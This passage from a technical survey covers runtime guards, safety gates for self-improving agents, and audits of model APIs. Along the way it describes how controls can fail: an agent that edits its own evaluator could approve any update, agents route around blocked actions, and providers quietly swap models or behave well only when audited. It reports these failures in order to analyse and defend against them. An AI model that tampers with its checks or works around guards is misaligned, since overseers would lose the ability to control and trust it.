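Both tests drew from the same pool of about 50,000 images. Reusing the pool is valid for a claim about accuracy on that pool, provided that each test uses a new random draw made after the candidate is frozen. It does not support a claim about images outside the pool, especially if the developer has adapted to earlier results. The revised paper also no longer counts several earlier training runs as proven improvements, because the plotted evidence doesn't support the acceptances reported in the first version.

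### Rules for agents that change themselves

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a harness, which is the surrounding prompts, tools and code. Letting an agent edit its own harness uses far fewer resources than retraining the model, so the number of proposed updates can grow very large.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for accepting such an edit. It must bring a large enough gain on tasks the agent currently fails, and it must not change performance much on tasks the agent currently solves. Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks. The first condition requires a gain worth at least 6 points of the overall score. The second allows an average change of at most 5 points on the tasks it solves. Even if every such change is a loss, the agent loses at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of the overall score on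 those tasks, so it gains at least 2.5 points overall.

Measurement error uses up much of this margin. If each of the three estimates (the gain, the change and the failure rate) may be off by 1 point, the guaranteed gain is 6 − 1 − 0.71 × 6 = 0.74 points. Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains of accepted edits add up over the series if the total probability of wrong estimates is limited.

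They also prove that this rule eventually stops accepting edits. As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to fix, but the rule still counts every permitted change on solved tasks as a loss. For example, if tasks are pass-or-fail, the permitted change is 5 points, and the measurement errors total 2 points, the rule accepts no edits once the agent fails fewer than about 6.7% of its tasks. A second version of the rule measures each candidate's actual losses on solved tasks, so it can keep accepting edits after the first version stops, though confirming the gains can take more and more evaluation as they shrink.

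Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a different failure, in which an agent that can keep enlarging its own model may come to fit its data perfectly but learn nothing general. For example, a polynomial of degree 99 can sort 100 points on a line into two classes in any pattern, even a random one. An agent with 100 training examples that raises the degree whenever its fit improves can therefore end up memorising noise, although every step looked like progress. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the standard guarantees of learning theory still hold under self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models the agent could reach. Their rule therefore requires a minimum improvement on separate validation data and caps the model's flexibility according to the amount of training data.

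These results assume that the test data come from a distribution that the agent doesn't influence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) examines agents that help produce their own training data and evaluations, and leaves open whether the known guarantees still hold for them. Sengupta's system adds an error budget and tests that remain valid however often the agent checks the results. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta switched off the test for harness edits in these runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the test works.

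The agent must also be unable to change the test. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. If the agent could edit this layer, it could approve any update, and the statistical guarantee would no longer hold.

### Whether a safety test must eventually stop progress

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that any gate that classifies updates as safe or unsafe must accept ever fewer good ones. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step n, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, the probability that it accepts a safe one. A system that keeps improving safely should satisfy

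Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, and the second prevents the gate from bringing progress to a halt.

The two conditions conflict when the gate can't easily distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones. Suppose the gate scores each update and accepts those above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe updates and on 1 for safe ones. If the threshold lets through 5% of unsafe updates, it lets through 26% of safe ones. Raising it until only 0.1% of unsafe updates pass means that only 1.8% of safe ones pass.

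More generally, Scrivens shows that TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δₙ falls as 1/n² and β is 0.75, TPRₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5, so its sum over all steps is finite. The restriction is also severe over finite runs. With a total risk budget of one expected unsafe acceptance over a million steps, the best possible gate in the bell-curve example accepts about 87 safe updates, even if every proposal is safe.

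A gate based on proofs avoids this trade-off because it never accepts an unsafe update, however many safe ones it accepts. Scrivens proposes one that resembles the boxes of safe weights described earlier. It starts from a model known to be safe by a margin m and uses a constant L that limits how fast the model's behaviour can change as its parameters move. Any model whose parameters are less than m/L away is then safe. If such a gate accepts half of all proposals, it accepts 500,000 in a million steps.

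#### How far the argument reaches

The mathematics is standard, and Scrivens notes several exceptions. The theorem covers risk budgets that shrink like a power of n. With a slower schedule such as 1/(n ln² n), a classifier can in principle meet both conditions, though the number of safe updates it accepts grows very slowly. The argument also matters little for short series of updates. A hospital that retrains monthly takes more than eight years to reach 100 updates, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough over that period.

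A more important limitation is that the argument assumes the evidence about each update is fixed. The non-inferiority tests above can use more test cases as the permitted error shrinks, which separates good updates from bad ones more clearly. In the table of sample sizes, the permitted error falls by a factor of 820 between the first test and the fortieth, but doubling the data keeps the chance of accepting the same improvement at 80%. Scrivens's extension to changing conditions requires the separation between safe and unsafe updates to stay bounded, and a growing test set violates that requirement. Progress may still stop for practical reasons, because detecting a gain of 0.2 points takes 100 times as much data as detecting one of 2 points.

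Wu and colleagues come closest to replying to Scrivens, though they don't cite him. They prove a similar result, that tests with a finite error budget and bounded evidence per update accept only a finite number of updates. For at most 512 binary observations, their upper limit on the expected number of accepted updates is 2⁵¹² times the error budget, which is far too large to predict when progress would stop. They also point out that the result can cease to apply when a system uses more evidence per update, and that controlling lifetime error does not by itself force a system to stop improving.

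The experiments in the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), fit this reading. Eighteen classifiers were tested on changes to a small robot controller, mostly using its 240 parameters or a summary of them, and all failed the two conditions. One rejected everything after step 42. But any classifier with a constant error rate, however small, automatically fails the first condition. Three other kinds of gate simulated each candidate in full, and two of them accepted no unsafe updates while still accepting 37 and 78 safe ones. Full simulation was about 2,000 times slower than the proof-based gate.

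The comparison with the proof-based gate is also uneven. When updates were the size used to test the classifiers, this gate accepted none of 500 because a typical update was about 21 times too far from the safe model. It accepted all 500 after Scrivens made the updates about 30 times smaller, but at that size a gate that accepted everything would probably have done equally well. For this test, Scrivens also estimated the constant L from sampled changes and multiplied it by 2.5 as a precaution. Scrivens has constants that are proved for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but they allow only much smaller steps.

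#### The evidence from language models

Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters added to the model. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, started at 16.3, and the model counted as safe if it stayed below 32.6. All 50 random changes inside the computed radius were safe. Scrivens reports this as a false acceptance rate of zero, provided that L is correct.

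L was again an estimate, this time from 100 random directions with a safety factor of 5. The estimate of 0.168 and the margin of 16.31 give a radius of 97, but the experiment used 2.53 because a separate rule capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector. The experiment therefore did not test the limit given by the theorem. Of 100 changes outside the 2.53 radius, 8 were unsafe. If any of those 8 was closer than 97, the estimated L is too small to hold over the full radius given by the formula.

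Fifty safe samples are also weak evidence of a zero error rate. If 5.8% of changes inside the radius were unsafe, 50 random ones would still all be safe about 5% of the time. The random changes raised perplexity by at most 0.05, but training moves the parameters in directions chosen for their effect, and changes in those directions could be far more harmful. Scrivens replies that a wrong constant is an engineering problem that better estimates can solve, while a classifier's errors are unavoidable when safe and unsafe updates overlap. The distinction is fair, but until someone proves the constant, the GPT-2 result is a statistical claim based on a small sample.

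Larger moves also require testing. When training reaches the edge of the safe region, the method needs a new region around the current model, and someone must first establish that this model is safe. Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and found no violations in 200 steps. A stricter check with 50 prompts then found 20 violations that the simpler check could not detect. Each new region depends on a check of this kind, which can pass an unsafe model, so a long chain of regions needs an error budget too.

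## Enforcing limits while the system runs

A harmful policy or update can pass a release test by luck, and a proof covers only the states in its input range. A runtime guard limits the damage in both cases by checking decisions while the system is in use. It can correct a decision, block it, or hand control to a simpler system.

### Correcting, blocking and switching

Projection moves an allocation to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a policy proposes 7, 5 and 3 units for three groups, a total of 15, but the capacity is 12. "Nearest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes, which here comes from taking the same amount from each group. The guard takes 1 unit from each, leaving 6, 4 and 2.

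This meets the cap, but if the third group has a guaranteed minimum of 3 units, the guard has caused a new breach. The guard has to apply both limits together, because a projection guarantees only the limits it includes. Holding the third group at 3 and taking 1.5 units from each of the others gives 5.5, 3.5 and 3.

A cap on the total also doesn't protect one group from a mistake about another. If the policy wrongly proposes 13 units for the first group instead of 7, the projection without a minimum gives the three groups 10, 2 and 0 units.

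Projection is usually applied to one decision at a time, whereas a shield blocks any action that would make a later breach unavoidable. The earlier rule against starting more small jobs once the policy has passed over job A five times is a simple shield, because it acts while the limit of six can still be met. A shield's guarantee covers the whole run, but only if its model of the environment is right.

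Looking ahead can require a lot of computation, so *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) moves most of it offline. At run time, the shield updates its estimates from new measurements, checks each proposed action against a formula, and calls a fallback policy when necessary. In the paper's experiments, shielding added at most 15% to the computation during training.

The third design, Simplex, switches to a trusted controller when the system gets close to an unsafe state. Al-Eryani (2026) explains in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that engineers then never have to verify the learned policy. They verify only the trusted controller and the switching rule, which are both small. This suits mobile networks, where a learned controller may have to act every 10 milliseconds.

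The system must switch to the fallback early enough to stay within its limit. Suppose a backlog must never exceed 30 units, it can grow by 2 units per step, and the fallback takes over two steps after the monitor detects a problem. If the monitor reacts to any backlog above 24, the backlog may already be 26 when it reacts and 30 when the fallback takes over. With a threshold of 25, the backlog could reach 31. The fallback must also be able to stop the growth as soon as it takes over.

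### Guards in operating systems and networks

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guards that combine a limit with a corrective action. Its example is a guard for LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond slowly, so that the system can read the data from another copy. If the model misses a slow response, the request goes to the slow drive. Once per second, the guard checks whether the rate of such errors is above 5%, and if so it turns the model off. In the paper's demonstration, average response times fell afterwards. The guard can only limit how long a high error rate lasts. It can't prevent the errors, because nobody knows that a drive is slow until it responds slowly.

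Other guards leave the learned policy in charge and make small corrections. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) first search for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than a conventional method would. This comparison excludes outages, in which every method does badly. They tested the video policy Pensieve, the congestion controller Sage, and the load balancer Park. In one scenario with occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than a conventional algorithm. In the worst scenarios they found, the three controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance.

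Their tool, REGUARD, compares the two methods' decisions in these scenarios and derives simple rules. For example, a rule might make the controller send slightly faster when packet loss is above the 95th percentile of its normal range and delay is low. If no rule matches, the controller's decision stands. The first set of rules closed 79–85% of the performance gap without hurting performance in normal conditions. Retraining Sage on the difficult scenarios recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage perform worse on ordinary traffic.

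REGUARD repairs weaknesses but doesn't enforce a hard limit. Its theorem guarantees that the controller's worst gap is at least as large as the one the search found, but gives no upper bound on the gap that remains after the repair.

#### Reserving a minimum share

A minimum share is easier to enforce. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) studies a language model service with several classes of customer, in which a learned component decides which requests to admit. A guard reserves a number of places per second for the protected class and serves protected requests before all others.

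Tsai distorted the learned component's predictions by four different amounts and did ten runs with each. None of the 2,880 protected requests missed its deadline with the guard, while 86–94% did without it. Serving protected requests first was essential. When Tsai removed this rule in another test but admitted the same requests, 71% of the protected ones were late. Giving protected requests priority delayed other customers' requests, about 98% of which missed their deadlines in one run.

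The 2,880 requests are weaker evidence than they seem, because requests in the same run share the same conditions. For each amount of distortion, ten clean runs are still compatible with a failure in up to 31% of runs. Tsai also derives a bound on the response time,

T ≤ s · (1 + ⌈B/C⌉),

where s is the longest time that one request takes to process, B is the number of reserved places per window, and C is the number of requests that the machine processes at once. The symbol ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With s = 660 milliseconds and B = C = 4, the bound is 1,320 milliseconds. The 40 runs reserved six places, for which the bound is 1,980 milliseconds, but the deadline was 1,820. The perfect result is therefore a measurement that the bound does not guarantee.

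### Shields for fairness

Fairness limits often apply to a series of decisions, so a shield must track past ones. *Fairness Shields* (2024) introduced shields that change individual decisions to keep the difference between groups within a limit. These shields guarantee this in every run of a fixed length, but over repeated periods the guarantee depends on an assumption about how rarely members of each group appear.

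Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, describe two companies that bid equally for advertising space. Each should get half of the space in the long run, and between 40% and 60% at any time after an initial period. Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100 places. Giving the next place to company B would reduce A's share to 40/101, which is below 40%, so a simple shield gives the place to A. Such a shield does nothing until the limit is close and then takes full control. If the original decisions favour B, A's share can stay near 40% indefinitely.

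Their alternative changes decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from a chosen point. Suppose the decision maker picks A 65% of the time. To hold A's share at 50%, the shield has to overturn 23% of the decisions in A's favour, since 0.65 × 0.77 ≈ 0.50. If the probability is 23% when A's share is 50%, higher when the share is above 50% and lower when it is below, the share settles at 50%. When the rate at which the decision maker picks A is unknown but constant, the shield can estimate it from past decisions. If the rate keeps changing, the shield can guarantee only a range.

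Cano and colleagues compared their shield with two earlier ones on 18 combinations of dataset and training method, including data on loans and criminal reoffending. The table gives averages after 500 decisions.

| Shield | Final difference between groups | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (gradual) | 2.6 percentage points | 24.7 |
| Static | 3.6 percentage points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 percentage points | 5.9 |

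The results differ partly because the shields had different targets. All three had a limit of 15 points, but only the energy shield also had a long-run target of at most 7.5 points. It missed that target in one of the 18 cases, where the difference was 9.5 points. The dynamic shield met its 15-point limit with about a quarter as many changes. Fewer changes are better because each one gives a person a different decision because of how earlier people fared.

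### Keeping an updated model close to the incumbent

A guard can also check a model update on every call. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez describe such a method, Reference-Tail Trust. It keeps the incumbent's weights but lets a learned update change the intermediate results inside the network. The system uses the adapted output only if no class gets less than a fixed fraction of the probability that the incumbent gives it:

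p_served ≥ e^(−H) · p_incumbent.

In the main experiment H = 1, so the fraction is about 37%, and the served output must be a blend that contains at least that much of the incumbent's answer. If the incumbent gives class A 90% and class B 10%, the served output must give A at least 33% and B at least 3.7%. B can therefore rise to 67%, which is enough to change the choice from A to B.

A second limit covers the whole call, which in this experiment classifies 4,096 items. If all the items count equally, at most one in 20 can use its full allowance. A checker computes worst-case bounds on how far the adapted output can be from the incumbent's, much as a verifier does for a range of inputs. If the bounds are too large even after a more precise calculation, the system uses the incumbent's output for the whole call. This happened in 7 of 2,048 calls.

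The researchers tested the method on a network that classifies research papers connected by citations. The average gain was 0.0065 nats per call, so the probability of the right class rose by a factor of about 1.0065 on average. They counted a call as a regression if its average loss rose by more than 0.002 nats. Twelve calls regressed, so with 95% confidence the true regression rate is at most 0.95% for calls like those in the test. Applying the whole update without these limits gave a smaller gain of 0.0039 nats, and its regression rate could be as high as 8.8%.

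Each call with the guard took 1.42 times as long as one pass through the incumbent, compared with 2.18 times for running the incumbent and the updated network one after the other. The speed advantage disappeared when the update was a fully retrained model: calls took 2.24 times as long with the guard and 2.00 times as long when running both models. A simpler method, which corrects the incumbent's final output under the same floor, took 1.25 times as long as one pass through the incumbent and gained 0.0056 nats.

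The floor guarantees that the served output stays close to the incumbent's, but not that it is correct. If the incumbent gives a wrong class 99% probability, the served output must still give that class at least 36%. The update may also overturn the incumbent's answer when that answer is right. A tighter limit of 0.002 nats on the whole call rules out regressions as the researchers define them, but also reduces the gain to 0.0020 nats.

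### Spending and action limits for agents

AI agents spend money whenever they call a paid model or tool. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. A single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public bug reports, so they don't show how common overruns are.

An alert sent after billing comes too late to stop the call that exceeds the budget. Before each call, Khan's guard reserves a high estimate of the cost, or refuses the call if the remaining budget is smaller than that estimate. After the call, it returns the unused amount. In 160 live tests, spending never exceeded the cap. The guard's default estimates are four to six times the actual cost, so with $0.40 left it may refuse a call that would cost $0.10. Counting the input exactly almost eliminates this overestimate but adds 0.9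 to 1.7 seconds per call.

The guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. Some models produce hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for but the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. For these models, Khan treats the guard as a second layer behind the provider's own limits on reasoning.

Agents working in parallel can also exceed a cap together even when each stays within it. Suppose $1 is left and two agents are each about to make a call costing $0.80. If both check the budget before either call is recorded, both go ahead and spend $1.60. In Khan's test of this fault, an unprotected counter allowed overspending in all 30 trials, while a counter that only one agent could use at a time allowed none. Khan's software also makes this mistake a compile-time error. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

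Limits on actions are harder to enforce because many concern meaning. *ActPlane* (2026) examines 1,361 rules from instruction files that developers wrote for agents.

| What it takes to check the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| One event in the operating system, such as deleting a file | 29% |
| A record of several events | 16% |
| The content of what the agent writes | 38% |
| An understanding of meaning | 17% |

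An operating system can therefore enforce at most 45% of these rules by watching events, and it can observe some events but not block them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules that distinguishes in advance between events the system can block and events it can only observe. The paper includes a proof that its translation of each rule into a running monitor is correct.

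*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compares several kinds of limit on agents' tool calls. Constraints on the calls and budgets improved safety most. Requiring approval for risky actions added protection but reduced the number of tasks agents completed. The test simulated these approvals, so it doesn't show how well busy people would review real requests.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate can enforce a rule exactly only if its memory lets it distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. A limit of three emails per day, for example, requires a counter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that exact enforcement is possible for some rules on a language model's output, but that nobody can guarantee a perfect guardrail in general. This result doesn't measure guardrails' error rates in practice.

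### How guards fail

#### Faulty measurements

Switching to a trusted controller is safe only if the monitor can detect whether the system is within the safety boundary. Many measurements in a mobile network come from phones and may be unreliable, so Al-Eryani proposes adding counters computed inside the base station. In one example network, adding three such counters raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

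A guard can also fail if it lacks correct information about which customers to protect. In a separate test of existing software, Tsai swapped the priority labels of two classes, and the same five requests that had all met their deadlines all missed them. Tsai's guard takes each customer's class from a verified identity before the learned component runs. This works only if the operator has secured that identity.

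A guard that reserves places by number can count them correctly and still admit requests that miss their deadlines. In a test where some requests were much longer than others, 62% of the protected requests it admitted missed their deadlines. Reserving by length removed these misses, but only because the guard rejected the 38% of protected requests that were too long to finish in time. The guard knew each request's length in advance in this test, but in practice it would have to estimate the length.

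#### Unsafe or overloaded fallbacks

A conventional fallback can be unsafe. Saxena and colleagues suggest a limit of 50 milliseconds for handling a page fault, which occurs when a program needs data that isn't in memory, but existing operating systems sometimes take hundreds of milliseconds. One remedy is to prove the fallback safe beforehand, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* does. Al-Eryani cites a version of Simplex that needs no such proof because it decides at run time whether switching is safe.

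A safe fallback can still be overloaded. When Tsai reserved places for 19% more work than the machines could handle, 69% of protected requests missed their deadlines. The operator must therefore keep reservations within capacity and decide what to do with any excess. When Tsai gave excess requests low priority instead of rejecting them, the share of protected requests that went unserved or finished late fell from 35% to 5% with a loose deadline. With a tight deadline, however, the share of reserved requests finishing on time fell from 77% to 69%.

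#### Frequent switching

Guards can conflict. One might add machines when responses are slow, while another removes them when costs are high. Saxena and colleagues warn that such guards can make a system swing back and forth, and leave the problem to future work. Hè and colleagues reduce conflicts by relearning the whole set of rules from all the evidence after each search, instead of adding new rules to old ones.

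A single guard can also switch a model on and off too often. The guard for LinnOS avoids this because it turns the model off and has no rule for turning it back on, but the system then loses the model's benefits even after conditions return to normal. The operator could let the model keep predicting in the background, so that its errors can still be measured while it is off, and reactivate it only once its error rate has stayed well below 5% for some time.

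#### A policy that keeps pushing against its guard

A policy trained without a guard may keep proposing forbidden actions, so the guard determines most of the actions taken. Training with the guard on doesn't necessarily solve this. In the projection example, a proposal of 7, 5 and 3 units becomes 6, 4 and 2, but so does a proposal of 8, 6 and 4. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the smaller excess. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and examines penalties as a remedy. If the penalty equals the distance the guard moves the proposal, it is √3, or about 1.7, for the first proposal and twice that for the second. Training then favors proposals that are already within the limit.

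An agent may also respond to a blocked action by trying something else. A guard that does well on recorded runs can do worse in use, because the recordings don't contain what agents do after a block. Ray tests for this by rerunning the agents with the guard in place.

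## Auditing a system from outside

Suppose the hospital sends each scan to a classifier on the developer's servers and gets back a verdict. The developer has a certificate for an approved version, but neither the hospital nor a regulator can see which version produced a given verdict. An outside auditor has to find out whether the approved version is in use and whether the model has changed by more than its limit allows. If the system allocates money or capacity, the auditor also has to check that it still treats groups fairly. The developer's release tests and change plan don't settle these questions, because the developer may have replaced the model since release.

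### The records an audit needs

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of each version, covering weights, code, settings and hidden prompts | Whether the version in use is the approved one |
| The limits, tolerances and subgroups, with dates | Whether the developer chose them before seeing the results |
| The test data held back, and who had access to them | Whether developers could have fitted the candidate to the test |
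| Every test, including failures | How much of the error budget is left |
| Every fallback, override and return to an earlier version | How often the model itself made the decision |

Failures are the easiest entries to leave out. Under the error budget described earlier, a developer who hides nine failed tests can run the tenth as if it were the first, which makes the permitted chance of passing a bad update 55 times as high. Fallbacks also matter, because if a runtime guard replaces a third of a policy's decisions, the allocations may look fair only because of the guard.

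The fingerprint is usually a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash almost certainly changes, so a developer who publishes the hash of each new entry can't quietly edit the record later. But a hash can't show that the record is complete or that the server is running the hashed file. An auditor can keep the developer from omitting failed tests by holding the test data and running every test in person. To learn what the server is running, the auditor has to query it or demand some kind of proof.

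### Testing for a shift in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, consider a regulator who certified a language model and can now only send it prompts. Each prompt goes to both the certified model and the current one, and a scoring program rates the two answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test treats the evidence as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and after each prompt multiplies it by

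(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the certified model's score, b′ is the current model's score and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, that tries to tell the two models' scores apart. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the stake can't become negative. The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%.

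If the change is within the tolerance, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the auditor checks the result after every prompt and stops at the first alarm.

Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 on every prompt. With no tolerance, the stake grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, passing 20 takes 67 prompts. With ε = 0.1, the stake shrinks slightly at each step, so the test never raises an alarm. Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, so real tests take longer.

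To show what values of ε mean in practice, Richter and colleagues measured known changes on the same scale. Changing only the settings that control the randomness of Llama 3's answers produced a distance of 0.0038, while a version tuned to refuse fewer requests was at a distance of 0.076. They also removed the safety training from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts and needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%.

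The test detects change, whether or not the change is harmful. In a translation experiment, it raised an alarm in nearly all runs after 100 prompts, even though the new model translated much better. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Unlike a non-inferiority test, the test assumes that the change is acceptable unless there is enough evidence against it, so an auditor who sends few prompts will usually find nothing. Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger.

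### Detecting a swapped or altered model

Cheaper tests skip the scoring and look for any change in the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token (a word or part of a word), together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. In experiments, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

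The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. The researchers had no independent record of what changed, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

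*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. With the randomness setting at zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one appears. Each check sends each of five such prompts three times. If both tokens are still equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will agree 1 time in 4, and this will happen on all five prompts about 1 time in 1,000.

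The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model.

Both methods in effect set the tolerance to zero. An alarm is a good reason to run a slower test of the behaviour that the limit covers, but it doesn't establish a breach, because new hardware or software alone can alter some answers.

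#### Swapping only some of the answers

A provider can also save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that works when the advertised model's weights are public. The auditor scores how improbable each response is under the advertised model. Honest providers choose different settings, which shift the scores across the whole batch, so the auditor corrects for this by finding the randomness setting that fits the batch best. Responses from another model tend to remain improbable after this correction. The auditor counts the responses that are still improbable and compares the count with a threshold set in advance from responses generated locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

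On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test never detected the swap, even with 400 requests.

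For models with secret weights, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's endpoint with the official one. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 production endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17%, which is high for a test that might lead to a fraud accusation.

#### What auditors have found on real services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. The figures are worse for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints on three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and another three deviated substantially from the official model.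 On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. Passing once also doesn't show that the endpoint will serve the same model next week, so an auditor has to repeat the check at times the provider can't predict.

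### Auditing fairness while the owner keeps updating

A full fairness audit can take months, and few owners can leave a model unchanged for that long. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) proposed choosing the audit queries so that any two models of a known type that give the same answers have nearly the same fairness score. The owner could then switch to any model of that type that keeps those answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026) relax this condition in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* because, they object, fixing so many answers almost determines the whole model and leaves the owner hardly any room to update it.

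In one approach, the owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and names a class of models it may switch to. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model is in use now. An update is permissible if it belongs to the named class and keeps the audited property within ε of its current value, or as near to that value as the class allows. The main example is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Weak auditing means finding one permissible model, and strong auditing means finding all of them.

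Under this definition, an update must keep the audited property nearly unchanged, even if its current value is bad. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, and ε is 1 percentage point. An update that approves 30% and 20% is permissible because the gap is still 10 points. An update that approves 55% of both groups is not permissible, even though it removes the gap. An auditor who wants to enforce a limit has to add a maximum gap and probably a minimum approval rate.

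#### What the new measure counts

The amount of data an audit needs depends on how flexible the named class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3, since a line can separate three points in all 2³ = 8 ways.

Many of these labellings give the same fairness gap. Suppose two of the three points belong to group A and one to group B. Approving either one of A's two points gives the same gap, and approving everyone gives the same gap as approving no one. The eight labellings produce only five different gaps: −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. Ajarra and Basu's SP (statistical parity) dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different gaps, here log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 instead of log₂ 8 = 3.

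The saving almost disappears for larger sets. With ten points in each group, there are only 21 possible gaps, but the general formula in a longer version of the paper, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), still counts 1,046,548 of the 1,048,576 labellings. The measure falls only from 20 to 19.997. Ajarra and Basu note that auditing needs as much data as learning, up to constant factors.

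#### What it implies for sample size

The number of labelled examples needed grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples this lower bound. The upper bound also depends on the balance between the groups. If only 5% of the sample comes from one group, the upper bound is about five times as high as for equal groups.

When the owner names a finite list of N possible models, the sufficient number is of the order of

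(18/ε²) · ln(8N/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of error. With 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 points and δ = 5%, this is about 86,000 examples. A million models would need about 136,000, so a longer list costs relatively little. By comparison, estimating the gap of one frozen model to within 5 points takes at most about 770 people from each group. Auditing every new version separately would therefore use less data for the first 50 or so updates, though the general bound is pessimistic and a series of separate audits needs its own error budget.

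If the class of models has unlimited flexibility, no sample is large enough. One audit therefore can't cover every future version if the owner reserves the right to switch to any model.

Ajarra and Basu ran small experiments on two datasets, one on criminal reoffending and one on students. They audited a simple statistical model that the owner might replace with a neural network or a random forest. They report that errors in the estimated gap stay below their tolerance of 0.5 points, but their summary for 1,000 samples lists errors of 2.3 and 0.8 points.

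### Owners who behave well only towards the auditor

All these tests assume that the auditor gets the same treatment as everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption was false. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

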